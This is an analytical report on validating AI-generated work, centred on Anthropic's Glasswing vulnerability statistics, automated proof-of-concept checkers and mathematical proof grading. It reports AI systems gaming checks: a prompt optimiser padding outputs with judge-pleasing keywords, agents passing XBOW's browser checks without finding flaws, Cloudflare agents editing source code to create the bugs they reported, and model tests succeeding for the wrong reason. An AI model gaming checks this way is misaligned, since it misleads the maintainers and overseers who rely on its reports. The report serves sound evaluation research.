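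Generators trained with reasoning judges also improved according to gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b is a language model too, and it can accept bad outputs. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics in which training raised the judge's pass rate while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. A second judge may therefore miss the problem, but human labels or an answer key could reveal it.

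Changing a generator's prompt can inflate its scores without any change to its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that automatically rewrote another model's prompt to raise its scores. The program found that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it had the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This raised the score even though the passage added no meaning.

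Lyft and Anthropic both return the evaluator's criticisms to the generator, which could have a milder version of this effect. When Rajasekaran's web design criteria included the phrase "museum quality", the designs started to look alike. Scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. Labels collected on first drafts may misestimate the evaluator's specificity on revised work, so developers need to label some final outputs too.

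## Anthropic's vulnerability programme and its 94 percent confirmation rate

Lyft's linguists eventually see every translation, but Anthropic's vulnerability programme produces findings much faster than experts can review them. Its published 94 percent confirmation rate is therefore based on about a sixth of the findings. These are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most dangerous.

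In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used a then-unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security holes in their own software. Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing. Anthropic's public dashboard shows much smaller numbers because it covers only the open-source scans.

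### From candidate to patch

The dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage between discovery and repair (Anthropic, 2026). These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | Anthropic, which passes candidates to the firms |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 | Anthropic and the firm |
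| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | Anthropic, sometimes at a maintainer's request |
| Total reported | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it is real and how severe it is. If the problem is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainer. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer replied, so a reply rejecting the report would count. "Patched" means that the maintainer released a fix after receiving the report, though users may not have installed it.

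Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings (31%) are listed as reported through the firms. Some of the rest are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 reports, 63% of all reports, went to maintainers without the firms' check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

In the May version of the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) described all 1,129 direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. By November, Anthropic had removed that description from the label, and requests were only one of the reasons for sending a report directly. Its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still describes its reports as "generally" confirmed by a human researcher.

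Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, which sends Claude's unreviewed reports straight to open-source projects that sign up, so their maintainers are the first people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the shortage of people to validate findings as the bottleneck. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

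### What the 94.2% measures

Of the 6,376 findings reviewed, 6,009 (94.2%) were confirmed. Anthropic calls this percentage the "true positive rate", which in statistics means sensitivity, but it is the precision among the reviewed findings, with the firms' verdicts taken as correct.

Sensitivity is the share of all the vulnerabilities in the scanned code that Claude found. It can't be calculated here because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the code contains. Suppose it contains 1,000 and Claude reports 106 findings, 100 of them genuine. Claude's precision is then 94%, but its sensitivity is 10%. A maintainer who reads the 94.2% confirmation rate as sensitivity might wrongly conclude that a scanned project has few vulnerabilities left.

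The rate also includes bugs that someone has already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, because a finding is valid as long as the bug is real. Maintainers may leave a bug alone because users cannot normally reach the faulty code, or because the bug falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to resist).

The way duplicates are counted can change the confirmation rate considerably, as an early test of OSS Scanner shows. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. One was invalid, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The rate is 99% if duplicates count as valid and 88% if they do not.

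Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. However, patches arrive slowly, and their number depends on how much time maintainers have. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports sent, but that share is a poor measure of how many of the other reports are false.

### The candidates nobody has reviewed

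The firms had reviewed 16.8% of the candidates by November. Without any assumption about the other 31,590, the share of all candidates that are genuine can only be placed between two bounds:

- If every unreviewed candidate is false, 6,009 of the 37,966 are genuine, or 15.8%.
- If every unreviewed candidate is genuine, only the 367 that the firms rejected are false, and the share is 99.0%.

Between these extremes, the share depends on how many of the unreviewed candidates are genuine:

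overall share = 15.8% + 83.2% × share of unreviewed candidates that are genuine

If half of the unreviewed candidates are genuine, the overall share is 57%. The overall share equals the published 94.2% only if the unreviewed candidates are genuine at the same rate as the reviewed ones. Both figures also depend on the firms' verdicts being correct.

The reviewed candidates had higher severity ratings than the candidates as a whole. By May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks. Candidates with those ratings made up 1,752 of the 1,900 that had been reviewed, or 92%. The other 148 were among the 16,817 that Claude had rated medium or low, so fewer than 1% of those had been reviewed.

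Selecting findings by severity does not necessarily inflate the confirmation rate. If the 1,752 serious findings are all among the 1,900, subtraction shows that the firms confirmed 139 of the 148 lower-rated findings, or 94%, slightly higher than the 91% for the serious ones. But 148 is a small sample, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how those findings were chosen.

Anthropic could narrow the bounds by having the firms review a random sample of the remaining candidates. A sample of 400, just over a sixteenth of the number they have already reviewed, would give a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points for the unreviewed candidates and about 4 for the whole programme. Reviewing the most dangerous findings first is sensible for security, but it leaves the confirmation rate for the rest unknown.

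The same uncertainty affects a forecast in the May update. Anthropic predicted nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities by multiplying the 6,202 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical by 62.4%, the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers had confirmed at that level. This assumes that reviewers would confirm the 4,450 unreviewed candidates at the same rate as the 1,752 reviewed ones. Without that assumption, the number could be between 1,094 and 5,544.

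### Why the May and November rates differ

The two published rates, 90.6% in May and 94.2% in November, cover different sets of findings.

| | Rated high or critical by Claude, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | | |

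The two columns for all severities are the most comparable, and the confirmation rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% between them. If the November counts include all of the May ones, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 findings they reviewed between the two counts, or 95.7%.

Even in these columns, the higher rate could come from better models, easier projects or a different selection of candidates. The May figures cover Mythos Preview alone, while the November figures include other Claude models and findings from as far back as November 2025. Anthropic also triaged some of the May findings itself. The mix of projects may have changed too, since the number with reported vulnerabilities grew from 281 to 680.

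### How severe the bugs are

Claude overrated the severity of some valid findings. In the May review, 493 of the 1,587 valid findings that it had rated high or critical (31%) turned out to be medium or low.

Agreement looks much better in November. Anthropic published a comparison of Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
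|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases. The firm's rating was lower than Claude's in 169 cases and higher in 56. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) at one of those levels. In May, they had kept only 69% of the valid ones.

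Much of that difference may come from selection. The November comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises reporting critical and high-severity findings, so a finding that a firm downgrades to medium is less likely to be listed. The May figure included every reviewed finding that Claude had rated high or critical, including those the firms downgraded. The firms' agreement with Claude may also be less independent than it looks if they see Claude's rating before giving their own.

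Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings much less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity's (2026) analysis for the security company VulnCheck, looked in September at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical.

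Anthropic's explanation is that Claude rates findings without access to each project's own severity rules, and one maintainer may rate a bug critical that another would rate low. Garrity suspects that the model applies a generic standard. In an earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), Garrity complained that the ledger omits the metrics behind the ratings, which outsiders would need to find the cause. Maintainers' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they exist mostly for findings with a published security advisory and overworked maintainers have a reason to rate bugs low.

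For vulnerabilities reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for those rated high or critical and after 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. An inflated rating could therefore give a maintainer 15 days less to write a fix. Anthropic's policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating when they disagree.

### What curl's maintainers found

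The curl project's verdicts show how much the answer depends on the question. curl is a program and library for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May.

The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and found that another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, in which the model had mistaken behaviour described in curl's documentation for a flaw.

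The model had reached its verdicts by checking its own work. Several subagents read the files, and every candidate was then "re-verified by direct source inspection in the main session". This resembles the follow-up questions that made models lenient in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. But without a comparison from a fresh session, the case cannot show that self-approval bias caused the mistakes. The model may have overlooked the documentation or misunderstood curl's guarantees to its users, and a fresh session could have made the same error.

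The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. So in this scan, the model was much better at finding bugs than at deciding whether they were vulnerabilities.

A larger batch followed in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' initial verdicts on 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one of them medium and 44 low.

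| Maintainers' verdict | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or documented behaviour | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The report in the "completely wrong" row recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

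In November, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's rate is more comparable to the 91%, because it includes real bugs outside a project's threat model. By that standard, the firms might have confirmed many of the 36 reports that curl's maintainers called ordinary bugs.

The number of unreviewed candidates that would be confirmed depends heavily on whether reviewers count all real bugs or only vulnerabilities. If all 31,590 were like curl's November reports, about 28,800 would be real bugs, but the maintainers would consider only about 3,500 to be vulnerabilities. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate. curl probably has a lower rate of undiscovered vulnerabilities than most projects, because its code has gone through years of automated testing and paid audits, and other AI tools had prompted between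 two and three hundred fixes before the May scan. Almost all of the November findings also had low ratings, whereas the firms mostly review serious ones.

The curl maintainers had also begun rejecting more reports of problems that are very unlikely to occur in practice, partly because they have more reports than they can handle. In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

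A count of confirmed vulnerabilities weights them all equally. In autumn 2026, Stenberg described one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with OSS Scanner. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl's maintainers rated its severity high. The flaw was a memory error, and the May scan had reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the scan missed it, and a confirmation rate does not count missed flaws.

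### Withdrawn and duplicate findings

VulnCheck doubts the confirmation rate. In September, Garrity noted that the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and questioned how the rate could be 91.4%. The gap between the two counts had widened by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | September | November |
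|---|---|---|
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,670 |
| Confirmation rate | 91.4% | 94.2% |

A "withdrawn" finding is not necessarily false, which weakens the argument. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company marks an entry as withdrawn if it has retracted the finding, if the finding duplicates a known issue, or if someone edited the details and the finding received a new entry. Only a retraction suggests that the finding may have been false. A known issue is a real bug, and an edited entry can describe one too.

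In the worst case, where all 419 withdrawn findings were false and the firms had wrongly confirmed every one, the number confirmed would fall from 6,009 to 5,590, and the rate from 94.2% to 87.7%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since some of the 419 must have been edited or already known, and others may never have gone to a firm. Outsiders cannot classify all 419, because an entry withdrawn before Anthropic reveals the finding shows only a code and a date.

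Duplicates do not make the rate wrong either, since Anthropic openly includes them. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A bug that someone else had already reported would normally be listed as "withdrawn". This does not fit well with VulnCheck's interpretation that the rise in duplicates is a sign that other people are finding the same bugs while Anthropic's reports wait.

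Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger, so Claude's 6,009 confirmed findings may describe considerably fewer than 6,009 bugs. If all 1,670 duplicates had gone through the firms and been confirmed, 4,339 confirmed findings would remain without them, and the confirmation rate would be 92.2%. Anthropic's total for findings reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

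Garrity's better point is that maintainers, who know the project best, judge the findings after the firms' review, and their verdicts do not change the confirmation rate. If a maintainer decides that a confirmed finding is not a vulnerability, it can still count toward the 94.2%. The rate therefore measures how often the firms accept Claude's findings, and the curl results suggest that maintainers who apply a stricter definition would accept fewer.

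The number of fixes is also less certain than it appears. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes, while the dashboard lists 629 for the same period. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic normally waits after a patch before publishing the details, but Garrity found enough mismatches between the dashboard and the ledger to suspect that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully.

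### Protecting the record from later changes

Most of the evidence for the programme comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected to having to trust the company while it withheld the details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched vulnerability would help attackers. The ledger uses a technique called a hash commitment to let outsiders check some of the record later without seeing it now:

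1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a document with a fixed format. They include the project, the location of the bug, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public function that turns any file into a code of 128 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. The ledger shows the hash but not the document.
3. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

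Changing a single character in the document produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash. If Claude's committed rating was critical and the maintainer later calls the bug low, Anthropic cannot pass off a document with a lower rating as the original. When a firm revises its own rating, the published page shows both the new rating and the committed one. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, so it cannot quietly delete a finding that turns out badly.

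The hash does not establish when Anthropic wrote the document. The commitment date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared in the ledger, which Anthropic updates in large batches. Copies made by other people are better evidence. For example, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public mailing list the day after the ledger opened, recorded that the ledger had 1,611 entries. A copy of the hashes themselves would allow a stricter check, because it would reveal any that later disappeared or changed.

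A commitment also does not prove that a finding is true, since a false report can be hashed too. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, not all 6,376 that the firms reviewed. This means that even after Anthropic has published every document in it, outsiders will not be able to recalculate the 94.2% without the verdicts on the 367 findings that the firms rejected.

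## Security tools that confirm a finding by running it

Anthropic's programme produces more candidate vulnerabilities than its outside firms can review. Several developers have tried to ease this kind of reviewer shortage with tools that confirm each vulnerability automatically before an expert sees it. These tools require a proof of concept, usually a short script or input file that makes the program misbehave in the way the report describes. What a successful run proves depends on who wrote the proof of concept and what counts as success.

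### XBOW's planted markers

XBOW sells AI agents for offensive security ("offsec"), which look for security holes in web applications by attacking them. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained why XBOW did not ask a language model which findings were real. Models had very high false positive rates on this question, although the talk gives no figure. Because few candidate findings are real, most of those the models accepted would be false. Letting the model run commands did not solve the problem. One agent appeared to have read a target's password file, but because of a quoting mistake it had read the file on its own machine.

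XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence that ordinary code can check. The most reliable evidence is a marker planted in the target:

1. Someone generates a long random string and stores it where an outsider should not be able to read it, such as a private file, a database table or another user's profile.
2. The agent learns where the string is, but not what it says.
3. If the agent returns a string, a program checks whether it matches the planted one.

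The testing system doesn't hold the string either. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, it receives only the location and a hash, the same kind of code that Anthropic publishes in its ledger. The program hashes the agent's answer and compares the two hashes.

A report without the string fails, however persuasive it is, and guessing the string is practically impossible. A match shows that the agent obtained protected information, provided the string was protected. If the string also appears in a log or a copy of the source code, an agent can find it without finding a flaw. XBOW advises customers to keep the strings out of such places and to replace them after each test.

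Planting a marker requires access to the target, so on other people's websites XBOW checks for visible effects instead. For example, cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. XBOW tests for it with an automated browser, which opens the address that the agent supplied, looks for an agreed message and checks that the message came from the target site.

Agents learned to pass these checks without finding a flaw. An early version of the browser check accepted addresses that did not lead to the target. Another version ran in a browser with a standard protection switched off, and an agent exploited this. Dolan-Gavitt considers markers harder to cheat because a random string is hard to predict.

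The evidence a check requires also affects how many genuine flaws it misses. To confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, XBOW could ask the agent for the contents of one standard file, which are easy to supply but also easier to fake or accept by mistake. It could instead ask for a program that returns any file the checker names. That is much stronger evidence, but an agent that has found a genuine flaw may fail to write the program.

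#### Flaws that a marker cannot test

Markers work for flaws that expose secret information. A flaw that lets someone shut down a service may expose nothing, so it needs another kind of check. Dolan-Gavitt also described errors in business logic as inherently difficult to validate automatically. Suppose a shop's website lets customers approve their own refunds. A program can check whether the approval goes through, but not whether the shop intended to allow it.

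For some of these flaws, XBOW again uses a model's judgment as part of the decision. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, explains that most of XBOW's checks are deterministic, but that it compares complex business-logic findings with a generated description of the threats to the application. XBOW also divides difficult claims into smaller ones. Ziegler (2026), in *AI for Pentesting*, describes testing whether an application exposes private records by verifying first that a page exists, then that it refers to a record, and then who can open that record. Checking each step catches a mistake before the agent builds on it.

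#### What XBOW found

XBOW tested its agents on software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. It ranked about 25 million repositories by popularity and by how much they resembled real web applications, then ran the agents 100 times on each selected program for each of several types of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and 22 had received CVE numbers. About 650 more issues were waiting because finding the maintainers and sending reports was the hardest part to automate.

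The talk's title claims zero false positives, but its results don't include a count of false findings. The marker also played a smaller role than the title suggests, because about 61% of the reported vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting or redirects to another site, which XBOW checks with a browser.

### OpenAnt's review and test

OpenAnt, an open-source tool from the security company Knostic, puts each candidate finding through an argument and then a test. Korda and Evron (2026, *OpenAnt*) ran it on eight widely used projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress.

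| Stage | Remaining | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 | |
| Reachable from outside | 2,281 | Ordinary code |
| Exposed to an attacker | 586 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Kept after adversarial review | 190 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Reproduced in a test | 144 | A test written by Claude Sonnet 4 |

In the adversarial review, the model plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator password. It must try several approaches and record what stops each one. The flaw must also harm someone other than the attacker. For the test, Sonnet builds a small isolated environment and writes a script that tries to reproduce the problem and reports the result.

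Korda and Evron treat the 186 candidates that the review rejected as false positives, and call the 75.8% reproduction rate "independent validation" of the review. Nobody established which of the 376 candidates were genuine, so neither figure is an error rate. Korda and Evron avoided standard test sets because models may have seen the answers in training. That concern is reasonable, but experts could have checked a sample of the accepted and rejected candidates.

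The 46 findings that OpenAnt failed to reproduce are not all false. Thirteen tests did not reproduce the problem and one was blocked, but 24 were inconclusive and eight ended in errors. The reproduced findings are also less certain than they look, because the same model writes the test script and defines what counts as success. OpenAnt then deletes the test, so a maintainer can't rerun it.

### Tests that succeed for the wrong reason

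A model-written test can report success even when the vulnerability is absent. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited AI-generated demonstrations for 102 known vulnerabilities. Chen reran 30 that had produced a sign of success, such as a crash, on versions of the software that should have contained the fix, and the sign still appeared in 20 cases. One script crashed OpenSSL by passing an empty value directly to one of its functions, which can crash any version.

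In these 30 cases, the scripts' built-in success checks reported success for 11 of the 20 demonstrations that also worked on the supposedly fixed software, a false positive rate of 55%. They recognised only six of the other ten. The sample is small and comes from one collection. Some of the supposedly fixed versions used old software sources that had never received the fix, so the true false positive rate could be lower.

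The Ethereum Foundation's security team has seen similar mistakes in its own searches. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes crashes that occur only in a debugging version that users never run, and demonstrations that rely on a hand-built internal value that no real input could produce. The team therefore requires a demonstration to run for someone who didn't write it, then separately checks whether an attacker could reach the fault in a normal configuration. A person makes the final decision.

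### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies, scans its own code with a longer series of filters. Agents had sometimes edited the source code so that their demonstration would work, then reported the bug they had created. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the rules meant to prevent this:

1. The agent that finds a flaw must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses. It must also supply a patch and a test that runs on the untouched code.
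2. Ordinary code checks that the files it cites exist and that the patch and test are readable as code.
3. Another agent, which cannot report findings of its own, tries to disprove the claim.
4. A different model removes duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in Cloudflare's live systems.
5. Before the patch goes to a person for review, the test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code.

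The last step resembles Chen's comparison with fixed software, except that agents write both the patch and the test.

Cloudflare deliberately has its discovery agents over-report, because small flaws can combine into serious ones. The agents would probably over-report anyway, since a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026).

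| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding another tool's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misdirected or low risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers | 7,245 |

The roughly 8,700 candidates dropped before the second row include duplicates and findings that still needed manual reproduction, so that figure is not a count of false positives. Cloudflare does not publish how many of the 7,245 its engineers accepted, or estimate how many flaws its scans miss, but repeated scans keep finding new ones.

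Using a second model may help less than the design suggests. Cloudflare uses one model throughout the discovery half, including for the agent that tries to disprove each claim, and switches to another only for the second half. That half set aside 1,154 (14%) of the 8,399 findings left after removing duplicates, and some of the findings it set aside were real bugs that posed little risk. The two models may also make some of the same errors.

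The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to better background information for the discovery agents, but a more lenient validator would have the same effect. Manually checking a sample of findings accepted before and after the change would help distinguish the two explanations.

Cloudflare's service for customers uses the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, to search for flaws and to validate them, as Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*. The findings then go through checks outside the model and a review by Cloudflare's staff.

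### Blind re-execution

A checker may accept a report because it is convincing. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) gives this as a reason to test findings by running them. Blind re-execution also withholds the discoverer's reasoning. The checker receives the claim and the steps to reproduce it, runs the steps itself and judges the result.

*Blind Verification*, part of the documentation for the small open-source scanner pwnkit, gives an example involving a chatbot. The scanner's first agent sends the chatbot a forbidden instruction, and the chatbot repeats the instruction while refusing to follow it. The agent records a success because its own words appear in the reply. A second agent, which isn't given the first one's expectations, repeats the request and identifies the reply as a refusal. According to the documentation, this second check removes 30% to 60% of findings,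 but it doesn't include how many of the removed findings were genuine.

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on 192 bug reports, half genuine and half false. One agent checks the report against the code, another builds a demonstration of the bug, and a third reruns the demonstration in a fresh workspace. The third agent sees the report, the demonstration and the earlier logs, but is told to trust only its own run. The researchers built one version on Claude Code and another on OpenAI's Codex.

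Without AnyPoC, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex almost always produced a supposed demonstration, even for a false report. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. With AnyPoC, these rates fell to 15% for Claude Code and 4% for Codex.

Half of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected, which favours AnyPoC in this test. The other 48 came from outside users, and the projects' developers had rejected them. Of these 48, the Claude version accepted eight and the Codex version accepted one, so the improvement does not depend on the favourable half.

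The earlier stages removed most of the 96 false reports. On average, only 15.5 reached the blind checker, which rejected 6.5 of them, or 42%. It accepted the rest, though these were presumably the hardest cases. Unlike XBOW's program, the checker is a model that sets its own criteria for a successful run.

### Genuine flaws without a demonstration

AnyPoC is so strict that each version failed to produce a valid demonstration for more than a third of the 96 genuine bugs. Of the 48 bugs that people had reported, the Claude version missed 24 and the Codex version missed 22. These figures are probably fairer, because the other genuine bugs came from a search in which the researchers had used AnyPoC itself to sort real reports from false ones.

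In the earlier example, a first evaluator accepted 95 genuine vulnerabilities and 495 false ones. If the Codex version performed as it did on the human reports, it would keep about 51 of the genuine findings and 10 of the false ones. Precision would rise from 16% to 83%, but the list would lose about 44 genuine vulnerabilities.

These tools lose some types of flaw more often than others. OpenAnt reproduced 16 of 18 findings about access to files, but only two of six about exhausting a server's resources. Timing-dependent flaws are also hard to reproduce in a small test environment. Blind checks can lose flaws that need preparation. For example, pwnkit rejects an attack on a chatbot if it works only after several earlier messages, even though a real attacker could send those messages.

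In *Xint's False Positive Rate*, Leano (2026) argues that a tool with no false positives is probably missing important bugs. Xint, a commercial scanner, also reports near misses and flaws that are dangerous only in some configurations. Leano claims a false positive rate below 25%, based on staff attempts to reproduce the findings Xint rates most severe. In three published scans, staff failed to reproduce 13 of 65 findings, or 20%.

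This figure is one minus precision for a selected group of findings. In the OpenSSL scan, for example, staff tested 17 of the 411 findings. The figure also counts every finding without a working demonstration as false, which conflicts with Leano's own argument that some of those findings deserve attention.

A tool can keep a finding it hasn't demonstrated without presenting it as confirmed. Cloudflare's rule is to treat a finding with no working demonstration as fake, but it holds some plausible ones for manual reproduction. Its agents can also request missing equipment, such as a computer with a particular operating system, and the task runs again once someone provides it. The agents had made 25,472 such requests by June 2026, so demonstrations may often fail because of the test environment rather than the finding.

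### Behaviour the owner intends

A successful demonstration can show behaviour that the software is meant to have. Dolan-Gavitt cites home storage servers, many of which deliberately let users read every file on the machine. A test that retrieves a planted marker from such a server would wrongly confirm a vulnerability. Developers classified two of AnyPoC's reports as intended behaviour, though they revised their documentation in response.

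XBOW's tool checks its own findings, and the verdicts on its reports show how often system owners still disagree with it. The company submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this.

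| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted, not yet resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Owners accepted 433 of the 678 reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided, or 64%. Counting duplicates as genuine, as Anthropic does, raises this to 72%. XBOW's staff had also reviewed the reports before submission, and some of its validators use a language model, so these rates do not measure the automatic checks alone.

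The remaining reports were not necessarily false. XBOW attributes many of the "informative" verdicts to programmes that exclude certain types of flaw, or flaws in other companies' software. XBOW's own staff withdrew most of the 36 "not applicable" reports.

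## Mathematical proofs checked by language models and by experts

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős posed in his papers.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then went further and called them "previously unsolved" in a post he later deleted. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot reports that "open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

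The search was still useful. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list the ten problems, along with published partial results on ten others. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved.

A correct solution may not be new. It may also answer the wrong question, either because the generator misread the problem or because the problem as written differs from what its author meant. Checking a proof's logic establishes only whether the proof is correct. Judging whether it is new and answers the intended question requires knowing where the problem came from and what mathematicians have published about it.

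### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how the agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, has a verifier check it, and revises it. In December 2025, its developers ran it for a week on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers.

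| Stage | Number | Share of graded answers | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | | |
| Answers accepted as potentially correct | 212 | | Aletheia's verifier |
| Answers graded right or wrong | 200 | 100% | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | Mathematicians |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | Specialists |
| New, at least for part of the problem | 4 | 2% | Specialists, after searching the literature |
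| New and complete | 2 | 1% | Specialists, after searching the literature |

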